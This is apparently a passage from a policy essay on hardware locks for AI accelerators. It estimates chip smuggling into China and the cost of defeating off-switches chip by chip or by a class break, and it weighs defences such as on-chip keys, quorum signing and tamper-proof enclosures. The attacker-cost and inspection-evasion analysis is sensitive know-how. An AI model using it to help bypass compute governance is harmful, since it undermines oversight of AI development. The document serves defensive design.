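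Fifty thousand unlocked B300s would matter much more in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. The unlocked B300s would have about one and a half times Horinger's computing power. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. The unlocked chips would equal roughly a third to four-fifths of that output.

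Smugglers already seem to move chips by the tens of thousands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 accelerators into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The median estimate in computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on sellers in the Chinese market. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

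A single diversion scheme may supply enough accelerators for a campaign of the size in the example. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 80,000 accelerators. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations behind the estimate, and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China.

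Trade records give some further support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the diversion of chips to China indisputable but says the exact volume is unknown.

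Rule changes can also put large numbers of accelerators on the market. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers then offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Some of these chips may go to lawful buyers, but smugglers could also bid for them.

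If a state can't replace the accelerators it ruins, the survival rate limits how much computing power it gets. A state that treated 466,000 accelerators at $1,000 each would spend $466 million. If 80 per cent survived, it would lose about 93,000 and keep about 373,000.

### How long the work takes

A class break can unlock a whole stock of chips within days, whereas a per-device attack takes time on each chip, and chips lose value while locked. Suppose each chip needs an hour on a focused ion beam instrument that runs 20 hours a day, plus a day of preparation by a technician. Ten instruments and 200 technicians could treat 200 chips a day, so the 62,500 chips in the example would take 313 days.

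According to Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 offers about 37 times as much computing power per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. This amounts to a doubling roughly every 21 months. At that rate, the same computing power costs about a third less after a year, so a year's delay in unlocking a $30,000 accelerator costs the attacker about $10,000 of its value, or $27 a day.

The next table applies that rate to campaigns of three sizes. It assumes that each chip goes into use as soon as it is unlocked, so the average wait is half the length of the campaign.

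| Chips treated per day | Instruments | Technicians preparing chips | Length of campaign | Cost of delay for 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 625 days | $430 million |
| 200 | 10 | 200 | 313 days | $210 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 63 days | $43 million |

At 100 chips a day, the delay costs about as much as the attack itself. If the state needed all 50,000 chips for one training run, every chip would sit idle until the last was unlocked, and the cost of delay would double. Hiring more people and buying more instruments is therefore worthwhile up to a point. Preparing the chips takes far more people than running the ion beams, so anything that let technicians prepare chips in batches would shorten the campaign considerably. This estimate does not address whether a state could run such a workshop or keep it hidden.

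Market prices give conflicting evidence about how quickly accelerators lose value. Hashrate Index found refurbished H100 servers on sale for only 24 per cent less than new ones. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with A100s, a model about five years old, roughly tripled in price in China between late 2025 and June 2026. Scarcity can evidently raise prices more than age lowers them, so an attacker who could resell the chips might lose nothing by waiting.

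But a state that wants to use its chips also loses the computing they could have done in the meantime. Benzinga reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server in China in April 2026, or about $110 a day per accelerator. Even after subtracting the electricity and other services included in the rent, that is probably several times the $27 in the table. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reported in November that B300 rents outside China had been falling as Asian data centres looked for American customers.

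Delay also affects the choice between the two kinds of attack. If 50,000 accelerators sat idle for a year while researchers looked for a class break, the loss at $27 a day each would be about $500 million, more than the cost of the whole per-device attack in the example. A state that already had the chips might start unlocking them one at a time while it kept looking for a class break. If it had not yet bought them, it could study a few samples first.

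### What Petrie's attacker could afford

Petrie's off-switch is mainly meant to stop a clandestine, non-state project with a $1 billion budget. Such a project could afford the $438 million cost of unlocking 50,000 H100s, but not the chips as well. Buying the 62,500 chips at $30,000 each and doing the work on them would cost $1.94 billion.

The project could afford a per-device attack on a total budget of $1 billion if one edit were enough to unlock a chip and four out of five chips survived. It could end up with about 25,800 unlocked H100s, or 11,600 unlocked B300s bought at $68,000 each. Both numbers are above Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips. Buying and unlocking enough H100s to reach that threshold would cost $388 million, of which only $88 million would go to defeating the lock.

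To keep the project below 10,000 H100s, a design must push the full cost of each unlocked chip above $100,000. If 80 per cent of the chips survived, the work on each chip would have to cost more than $50,000. If the work still cost $1,000, the survival rate would have to be below 31 per cent. B300s leave the project less money for the attack, so raising the cost of the work to about $12,000 per chip would be enough. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to raise the cost of the work by amounts like these.

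A project that stole its chips could spend more on unlocking them. If it stole 12,500 chips and 80 per cent survived the unlocking process, it could spend up to $80,000 on each one and still have 10,000 working chips for its $1 billion.

Petrie's more ambitious aim is to stop a state that attacks openly, and a state may have far more than $1 billion. The B300s on sale in Shenzhen need no unlocking, so their price suggests what an unlocked accelerator is worth to some Chinese buyers. Suppose a locked B300 cost $150,000 to buy and smuggle, and an unlocked one was worth $400,000. An attack costing $1,000 per chip would be profitable if at least 38 per cent of the chips survived. If 80 per cent survived, the attacker could spend up to $170,000 on each chip. The price of unlocked chips would presumably fall if tens of thousands arrived, but at 80 per cent survival the $1,000 attack would still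 be profitable if the price halved.

The attack in the example meets Rohlf's condition that the cost should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. But the attack adds less than a third to the price of an accelerator, in a market where some sellers ask five or six times the US price. A state may therefore be able to afford an attack that it has to repeat on every chip, even if it destroys thousands of them.

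## Could a state industrialise attacks made chip by chip?

Even if a state can afford to unlock 50,000 accelerators one at a time, it must still turn a delicate laboratory procedure into a routine that technicians can repeat every day for months. Experts disagree about whether this is realistic, and nobody appears to have published a trial on accelerators.

### Ansari's case that it does not scale

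Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They mostly attack the logic of a mechanism, for example by changing firmware where secure boot is weak or by disguising a workload. Existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries can also attack hardware, using side-channel measurements or voltage faults, but only on selected chips.
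- States have laboratories that can open chips, probe them, edit their circuits and reverse-engineer whole designs.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even states, the third tier, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. He sees more danger in a state planting a backdoor in a whole production run during design, packaging or manufacture. He therefore wants breaking a mechanism to cost the first two tiers more than complying with it, but considers it enough that tampering by states leaves evidence for inspectors to find later, as in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites.

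Ansari does not estimate the cost of editing thousands of chips, and whether the claim is right depends mostly on how many edits each chip needs. The table below assumes that one edit in 1,000 ruins the chip, an edit takes five minutes, and each focused ion beam instrument runs 20 hours a day. The error rate is invented, and the figures exclude the labour and losses from preparing the chips.

| Edits per chip | Chips that survive | Chips treated to get 50,000 unlocked | Instruments needed to finish in a year |
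|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50,050 | 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 50,500 | 6 |
| 100 | 90% | 55,300 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 136,000 | 1,550 |

At 1,000 edits per chip, the state would ruin about 86,000 accelerators, worth $2.6 billion at $30,000 each. At 3,000 edits per chip, it would have to edit about a million accelerators, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Ansari is therefore probably right about a design like Petrie's, if the attacker has to disable thousands of security blocks separately.

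But Petrie's blocks are still a proposal. If a mechanism depends on one check, a handful of instruments could do the cutting, and the claim that such attacks are economically implausible looks wrong. Even $20,000 of work would be only about 5 per cent of the price Ferreira found sellers in Shenzhen asking for a B300.

Ansari also raises a doubt about Petrie's design that weakens the argument from the number of edits. He thinks adding glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks makes each block's transistor budget tight. If designers left the detectors out, an attacker might find a voltage fault that upsets many blocks at once, which could be far cheaper than cutting each one.

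A state could also use the supply chain to make a chip-by-chip attack easier. Petrie and Aarne point out that states subject to a treaty might help design or manufacture the hardware that monitors them. Such a state could influence the design of an enclosure to leave it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Technicians would still have to attack every unit individually, but they would know exactly where to aim. The weakness might also be easier to pass off as an honest mistake than a hidden circuit would be.

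### What would each enclosure cost to open?

Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that physical protection will hold. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate what it would cost to defeat each additional device.

There is little public evidence to base an estimate on. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, and little information was available about how their defences worked. Accelerators are also harder to enclose than these devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure would have to let air or liquid through, or be thin enough to fit between the chip and its cooler.

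Labour alone probably wouldn't stop a state. Suppose a technician needs ten working days to open one enclosure and disable the mechanism inside. Doing this to the 62,500 accelerators in the earlier example within a year would take 2,500 technicians. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost $100 million, or $1,600 per chip. Destroyed chips could cost far more, as in that example, so the main unknown is the share of chips that would survive, which a state could learn only by ruining accelerators.

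### Why repetition might become routine

Petrie and Aarne also describe an open campaign, in which a state could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws. If they found one in the hardware, the state could set up systematic processes to disable the mechanism on many accelerators. The scale would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification took.

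A state might be able to industrialise these attacks because most of the skilled work comes at the beginning, as it did in Plin's laser attack on the RP2350. Once specialists have found the right place on an accelerator, they can record its coordinates, build a fixture that holds every chip in the same position, and program the instrument to align itself. Later operators wouldn't need to understand the circuit.

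O'Gara and colleagues partly support this view. They note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the methods chipmakers use to diagnose failed chips also help attackers. They suggest embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with, to make industrial-scale modification more expensive. That defence makes sense only if somebody might attempt such modification. But they also say that smaller features and additional layers of metal can make the right circuit harder to find and reach.

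Some of the skill, such as recognising when the beam has reached the right layer, may be difficult to write down. Thinned chips can also vary slightly in thickness and flatness. A state could train more operators, but they would probably ruin many chips while learning.

### Chinese repair workshops

Chinese companies already do delicate work on large numbers of Nvidia chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a repair trade that arose because Nvidia cannot legally service restricted accelerators in China. Two firms in Shenzhen said about a dozen companies offered repairs, and that they themselves mostly fixed H100s. Some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and more were starting to fail.

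One of the firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 its owners had created a separate company that repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It had a room for 256 servers where it could test repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them that year. It could repair up to 200 chips a month and charged about a tenth of a chip's original selling price.

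A single workshop treating 500 chips a month would need more than ten years to treat 62,500 accelerators. A dozen firms averaging 350 a month each could do it in about 15 months. That average is a guess and could be too high, since the two firms that spoke to Reuters may be among the largest, but a state could also pay firms to expand.

The repair fees give a rough price for the cheapest invasive attack, which replaces the H100's companion security device with a counterfeit. If each swap cost as much as an ordinary repair, modifying 50,000 accelerators would cost $70 million to $140 million, plus the cost of developing the counterfeit and of any chips damaged. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* put the black-market price of an H100 in China at $45,000 to $53,000, so the swap would add only about 3 to 6 per cent to the price of each chip.

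### Factories that convert gaming cards

Other Chinese factories have taken gaming cards apart to make hardware for data centres. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports of this from November 2023, shortly after the US extended its restrictions to Nvidia's RTX 4090. The card's processor was useful for AI, but its cooler took up three or four slots, so few cards fitted into a server.

TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) describes the conversion. Workers removed the cooler, took the processor and memory chips off the circuit board, and soldered them onto a new board made in China. They then fitted a narrower, two-slot cooler and tested the card with demanding graphics and AI programs. TechPowerUp noted that careless handling could ruin many processors and that nobody outside the factories knew how many survived.

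TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) cites a factory manager who told the Financial Times that workers there had dismantled more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, over four times as many as in November. At that rate, the factory could have processed 62,500 cards in 16 months. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reported that the factory was soon testing batches of processors from the RTX 4090D, a slower version of the RTX 4090.

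The trade later moved on to the RTX 5090, the 4090's successor. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a manufacturer moving processors and memory to custom boards with the help of factory automation. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) reports meeting a man in China who thought it no big deal to take a GPU off its board and replace the tiny balls of solder underneath. The reporters also found repair shops that salvaged components from dead boards and built cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

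### From circuit boards to circuits

The workshops and factories are good evidence that a state could attack circuit boards in large numbers. It could hire people who already know how to remove and refit expensive processors, and the conversion factory multiplied its output within a month. But skilled soldering would not defeat component pairing, which O'Gara and colleagues recommend as a defence. The parts of a paired board compare identifiers and do not run with parts they were not paired with.

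Editing the circuits inside a chip is much finer work than the soldering the workshops do. The solder balls under a GPU are typically a few tenths of a millimetre across, more than 10,000 times the width of the finest wires in an H100. Manufacturers design chip packages to be soldered to boards, so the workshops are repeating a normal production step under worse conditions. If a joint fails, they can often clean it and try again, whereas a beam that cuts the wrong wire may destroy the chip.

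None of the accounts describes anyone altering the silicon. The repair services in the Reuters report include running software tests, replacing broken parts, and finding and fixing faults in fans, circuit boards and memory. Reuters does not mention anyone opening the package that holds an H100's processor and memory. The conversion factories move separate memory chips, which are much easier to reach.

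Repair also puts less at risk, because the accelerator is already dead, whereas a failed attempt to unlock a chip can destroy one that worked. The conversion factories did risk working processors, but they handled gaming cards that cost about $2,000 at the time, and their failure rate is unknown. Even a high success rate at soldering would be weak evidence of the success rate with an ion beam.

A circuit-editing campaign could use these workers to remove chips, refit them and test the results. It would still need specialists to edit the circuits, and the best evidence about that work comes from laboratories that edit a few samples at a time. A state could probably organise board-level attacks on tens of thousands of accelerators within a year or two. It might be able to make one or two circuit edits per chip on the same scale and in the same time, but nobody has shown this publicly.

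### Keeping a campaign secret

The conversion trade became public without any effort by intelligence agencies. A user of a Chinese forum described visiting a factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Unwanted coolers and bare boards flooded the second-hand market, and one of the repair firms advertised its test room on social media.

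A secret campaign would avoid such obvious mistakes, but it would still have to recruit technicians, order instruments and obtain thousands of replacement chips. Foreign governments could notice any of these over several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that governments can use satellites and intelligence operations to watch a state without its cooperation. Satellites would probably be more useful for finding the data centre than the workshop, because fifty thousand H100s draw 35 megawatts for the chips alone, while ten ion beam instruments could fit in an ordinary building. An informer or an unusual equipment order would be more likely to expose the workshop.

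Petrie and Aarne expect a company breaking domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might become a whistleblower. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind. A state has more experience keeping secrets and might use hundreds of people.

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 200 technicians has about a 33 per cent chance of leaking within a year. A class break known to five people has a 1 per cent chance of leaking within a year and about a 5 per cent chance within five years. The 0.2 per cent rate is invented, and a leak may not reach anyone who can act on it, but at any plausible rate the larger group is far more likely to leak the secret.

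The small group also doesn't have to touch the chips in advance. The state can run its accelerators normally, pass every inspection, and use the class break only when a treaty collapses or a regulator stops issuing licences. If the break works through software, the state may be able to restore the original software before inspectors arrive, but it can't restore a wire that a technician has cut.

If a state waits to use a class break, the manufacturer may fix the flaw in new chips, or somebody else may publish it, as happened with Nvidia's Tegra X1. The state might therefore want a second class break in reserve, or a small workshop attacking chips one by one that could expand if the first break failed.

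### What inspectors can find

Inspections work well against per-device attacks because every altered chip is evidence that inspectors could find. Suppose an owner has 50,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 100 at random and recognise any tampering they see. If the owner will accept no more than a 5 per cent risk of discovery, they can alter only about 25 chips. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine, the number rises to about 50. That is far too few for an attack that has to alter every chip in the data centre, though it could be enough for a one-for-many attack.

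Inspectors may need to do more than look at the outside of a chip, because a cooler can hide an edit made through the back. Cutting a chip open to examine its layers destroys it. Tamper-evident seals are cheaper to check. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Data centres usually also have security cameras that a verification scheme could use.

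The owner would have to account for any chips destroyed in an attack. If the attack destroyed a fifth of 62,500 accelerators, that would be 12,500 chips. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner might report a small number of altered devices as lost, but ordinary failures would not hide a loss this large. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Even if every interruption had meant a dead chip, which is very unlikely, only about 3 per cent of the chips would have failed.

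Early discovery can also limit how much an attacker gains. Suppose a state has 62,500 chips that run on six-day operating licences, and it secretly unlocks 200 a day. If inspectors discover this after 100 days, the state will have unlocked 20,000 chips. The regulator can then stop issuing licences, and the other 42,500 will stop working within a week. The state can keep unlocking them, but in the meantime it will have lost most of its computing power. With a class break that bypassed the licence check, it could unlock all the remaining chips before their licences ran out.

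### States that do not hide

These methods depend on access to the chips or on consequences that the state wants to avoid. A state that has smuggled its accelerators will not admit inspectors, and a regulator cannot withhold licences that the state was never going to receive.

The Shenzhen repair trade suggests that public exposure may achieve little. Buying and repairing banned Nvidia chips is legal in China. The people who spoke to Reuters did not want to be named, but their companies were openly looking for customers. Location checks on future chips would not affect the H100s already in their workshops.

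Foreign governments could still respond to an open campaign, for example by tightening controls on new accelerators or ion beam instruments. But this would mainly affect the state's future purchases.

Ansari's standard, that an attack should leave evidence, is also of little use against a state outside any agreement, because the evidence would not show that the state had broken a promise. For states that break the rules openly, Petrie and Aarne therefore want enclosures that permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can reach the mechanism.

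## Which design choices stop a break from spreading?

A break spreads through whatever the chips have in common, so designers can limit the damage by making some of those features unique to each chip or batch. Chips of one model will always share some parts, such as the boot ROM and the logic that checks licences. For those parts, designers can only make mistakes and thefts less likely.

### Device keys made on the chip

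The HDCP video system failed because one authority calculated every device's key from the same table of numbers. A chip can instead generate its own key from random physical noise and send out only the public half. Extracting the keys from a thousand such chips would not help an attacker work out the key of another.

This also removes a target at the factory. Ansari says the H100's keys are fused onto the GPU during manufacture. If a factory machine generates the keys and then burns them into the chips, anyone who copies that machine's records has the keys to every chip in that production run.

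Bellemare compares two ways for a chip to make its own key. A random number generator produces a different number each time, so the chip has to store the first one permanently, usually in fuses that a laboratory may be able to photograph. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from manufacturing variations whenever the chip starts, so the chip stores no copy. But heat and voltage change the PUF's output slightly, so the chip needs extra circuits to correct the errors. Bellemare also warns that machine-learning attacks have broken PUFs designed to answer a very large number of different queries. Simpler PUFs that produce only one or a few keys are already common in commercial devices.

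Independent keys stop one extracted key from revealing others, and the extra circuits they need add little overhead to a large chip. But an attacker can still extract each key separately, and a firmware flaw may make the keys irrelevant.

### Matching keys to sales records

Independent keys are most useful if the regulator knows which chip each one belongs to. Petrie and Aarne describe a table of device public keys supplied by the manufacturer. Nvidia already supports such a table for checking attestations in data centres cut off from the internet. Under an international agreement, every party that monitors the factory could publish its own table, and outsiders could compare the tables for discrepancies.

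If each entry in the table also listed the buyer and the site, a regulator could reject any key that was not in the table, including invented keys that a blacklist like HDCP's would miss. The regulator could also detect and revoke a key that was used from two places or for several machines. This would defeat most attacks in which one broken chip responds in place of many intact ones.

A smuggler who extracted the keys from 20,000 chips and used each key in only one place would create no duplicates. Revocation also has no effect on an owner who never reports to the regulator, unless the chip also needs a licence. The records must be updated at every resale, and they show who holds how much computing power and where, which companies and governments may not want to disclose.

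### Licence checks with nothing to steal

A device key must stay secret, but a licence check can work with only the regulator's public key on the chip, and an attacker gains nothing by reading that. Pay-television cards and KeeLoq receivers lacked this protection. Petrie cites a circuit for elliptic-curve cryptography that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, which would have fitted within the gate limit that HDCP's designers set.

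No step in the check can rely on a secret. AMD's processors verified patches with a public key, but an earlier step used a secret key, which led to the EntrySign vulnerability.

A licence should also work only once and on only one chip. Petrie's 2025 design ensures both by tying each licence to a random number that one chip accepts once and no other chip accepts. The number is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so the owner has the inconvenience of needing new licences after every restart.

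The same idea could limit the damage from a leak of unrestricted firmware. Nvidia's developer driver removed the mining limit for anyone who downloaded it, because its signature was not tied to particular cards. If a manufacturer signed its test versions only for the device IDs of its engineers' own chips, a leaked copy would not run on other chips. This would add some work in the test laboratory but none for customers.

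### Separate keys for each batch

None of these measures helps if somebody steals the regulator's private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would work on at most 50,000 of them. A smuggler with 20,000 chips spread evenly across the batches could use it on only 1,000.

The regulator must store the batch keys separately, because a thief who gets into a vault containing all 20 can unlock every chip. Batch keys also conflict with Petrie's preference for wiring the public key into the silicon, since the factory would have to change at least one of its printing patterns for each batch. Writing the key into antifuses after manufacture would be easier, but Petrie avoids this because someone could then write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

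### Signing by a quorum

Under a quorum rule, a chip accepts a message only if enough independent parties have signed it, for example three out of five. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research on governable chips, proposed this for firmware updates.

Petrie and Aarne set out the check as a short program. It calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware, tests each signature against a list of approved signers, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures. The program must ignore repeat signatures from the same signer, or one stolen key used three times would pass. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace all the firmware than to make a small change to a setting. An update could also change the list of signers, so designers should protect that function especially carefully.

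If each of five key holders has a 5 per cent chance of having their key stolen during the life of the chips, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is about 0.12 per cent. If a single holder had the only key, the chance of theft would be 5 per cent. The 0.12 per cent figure assumes that the thefts are independent, which is doubtful if all five holders keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module.

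A quorum also makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or one government, to release a harmful update. But it slows the approval of urgent repairs, and if three of the five holders refuse, nobody can update the chips. A quorum suits firmware better than licences, since a manufacturer may release an update every few months while a regulator has to sign licences all day.

### How Petrie's embedded off-switch works

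The measures so far protect keys and licences. Petrie's 2025 design also tries to make the licence check very expensive to remove. Each of its thousands of small security blocks controls a simple task that the chip can't do without. One block might perform part of an addition. Another might send data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

Each block goes through the same steps:

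1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its task is switched off.
2. The block generates a random number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a separate licence for each number.
4. The chip delivers each licence to the right block, which checks the signature against the public key in its own circuits.
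5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for every operation it allows, and switches its task off again at zero.

The circuits that carry numbers and licences around the chip need no special protection, because a false licence fails when it reaches the block.

The signature circuit uses most of the 40,000 transistors in a block, because it has 9,000 gates that need about four transistors each. The random number generator may need only about 70 transistors. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100.

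### What it would cost to cut the blocks out

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block and in another that disabling a majority would be enough. If a majority is enough, an attacker would need about 5,000 edits to a chip with 10,000 blocks. Petrie does not estimate the cost of these edits. If each took an hour on a focused ion beam instrument, at the $100 to $350 an hour that Jonathan_H gives, one chip would cost $0.5 million to $1.75 million and occupy the instrument for 250 days at 20 hours a day. Editing 50,000 chips would cost $25 billion to $87.5 billion.

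If each edit took only five minutes, the attacker's cost would fall to between $42,000 and $146,000 per chip, which is still more than an H100 is worth but less than the price of a B300 in Shenzhen. The attacker would then worry more about ruined chips. For half the chips to survive 5,000 edits, no more than about one edit in 7,200 could ruin the chip.

The regulator would also have to sign many licences. If 50,000 chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block needed a daily licence, it would have to sign 500 million a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. Every member of a quorum would have to sign at the same rate. Using 1,000 blocks per chip would cut the load to a tenth, and the attacker would still need about 500 edits, which would cost $50,000 to $175,000 if each took an hour.

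Owners may also object to the data leaving their chips. Petrie expects about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per request and accepts that this could worry the operator of an isolated data centre, since somebody could hide secrets in the numbers. At 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes rather than 10.

### Ten thousand copies of the same mistake

If the blocks are identical, they all share one circuit design and one public key. If a design error made the signature check accept a signature of all zeros, an owner could send that signature to every block on every chip without using an ion beam. Stealing the regulator's private key would also open all the blocks, as would a method of forging ECDSA signatures.

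Ten thousand identical blocks on a chip make a per-device attack far more expensive but add nothing to the cost of a class break. If a class break costs $100 million and cutting out the blocks costs $500,000 per chip, the class break is cheaper for anyone who wants more than 200 chips.

Petrie's answer is to put several kinds of block on each chip. The simplest variation is to arrange the same circuit in different physical layouts. An attacker then can't program an instrument to repeat one set of movements at every block, although a logical mistake would still affect all of them. Other variations change how the block works:

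- Some blocks could use different signature algorithms, including ones meant to resist quantum computers.
- Some could replace the random number with the block's ID and a count of past licences. About 2,000 antifuses would be enough to count daily licences for five years.
- Some could use AES, a standard form of secret-key encryption, with a key known only to the block and the regulator.
- Some could use no cryptography. Such a block would hold 10,000 secret binary digits and ask for 50 of them, chosen at random, before accepting a licence. After 100 licences, an attacker who had seen them all would know at most half the digits, and would have to guess about 25 each time. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take about a year.

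The AES blocks and the blocks without cryptography put secrets back on the chip. An attacker would have to extract the secrets from each block separately, but the regulator must keep a copy of them all, and anyone who stole that copy could open every such block. These blocks are useful because they fail in different ways from the main design, though they aren't stronger in every respect.

Two designs would not be enough if an attacker needed to disable only half the blocks, because a class break of one design would disable nearly that many. With five designs of 2,000 blocks each, an attacker who had broken one would still have to make about 3,000 edits per chip. But the same organisation would probably hold the signing keys for all five, so it would have to store each design's keys separately.

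Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave room for glitch detectors and side-channel defences, but the main design seems able to use larger blocks. Blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of an H100. The main block also holds no secrets, so it chiefly needs the glitch detectors, because side-channel defences such as masking, which mixes secret values with random ones, mainly protect secrets. The AES blocks would need both. Space is a bigger problem for quantum-resistant blocks, which would be so much larger that a designer might fit hundreds on a chip but not thousands.

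### Enclosures that unlock the firmware

Scattered blocks have no protective boundary around them. Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect physically, but notes that it becomes a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne propose such a processor, which they call the guarantee processor, as part of a system named flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees).

The 2024 flexHEG memo called for a mechanism that nobody could bypass, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard in 2025. They consider the system secure enough if bypassing it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances.

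A manufacturer can protect the enclosure by using its wall as a PUF. The wall contains a mesh of conductors whose electrical properties differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh, derives a key from the measurements, and uses it to decrypt the accelerator's firmware. Cutting through the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key.

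Working out the key when the chip starts needs no battery, so this method protects a chip in storage or on a ship. But it can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the sensing circuits switch to continuous monitoring after startup, and delete the key and the decrypted data if they detect tampering.

Each enclosure has a different key, but the firmware is the same in all of them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all their devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Someone with a decrypted copy would still have to cut open each enclosure, but could then disable the guarantee processor and load the firmware into the accelerator, even if the key had been destroyed.

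A designer could encrypt something that differs from chip to chip, such as the settings that tune each accelerator's circuits. An attacker would then have to recover the settings for every chip. But Petrie and Aarne point out that someone who knew the tuning procedure could work out the settings again.

Physical destruction avoids the problem, because no copied file can repair a burnt circuit. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

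- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs without changing the main chip.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses could be spread through the circuits, with the chip working only while they held a particular pattern. An alarm would overwrite the pattern for good. Designers would have to include this from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, could destroy critical parts of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

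All three depend on sensors that detect the attack in time and on a power source that the attacker can't disconnect. They also make false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, the owner of 50,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each would lose 50 of them, or $1.5 million.

### How many chips should one enclosure hold?

A large enclosure exposes every chip inside to an attacker who opens it, and it is more likely than a small one to contain a chip that needs repair. In the table, the attacker wants 20,000 chips, opening any enclosure costs $20,000, and 2 per cent of accelerators fail each year. All three figures are illustrative assumptions, and a rack would probably cost more to open than a single chip's enclosure.

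| Enclosure | Enclosures to open | Cost of opening them | Chance that no chip inside fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 20,000 | $400 million | 98% |
| Tray of four | 5,000 | $100 million | 92% |
| Rack of 72 | 278 | $5.6 million | 23% |

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure once it is sealed, since an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance. But more than three-quarters of the racks would contain a dead accelerator within a year, so they suggest including spare accelerators to keep a rack working after a few failures. This would suit Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches. It would be harder with Google's accelerators, which pass data along a grid, because one dead chip disrupts the routes through it.

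An enclosure around the whole rack looks too large to resist a state attacker unless each chip also has some protection of its own. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a small enclosure around the chip and a larger one outside it. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to get through the inner enclosure, and the outer one would make it harder to bring such a tool close enough to use.

### What formal verification can now prove

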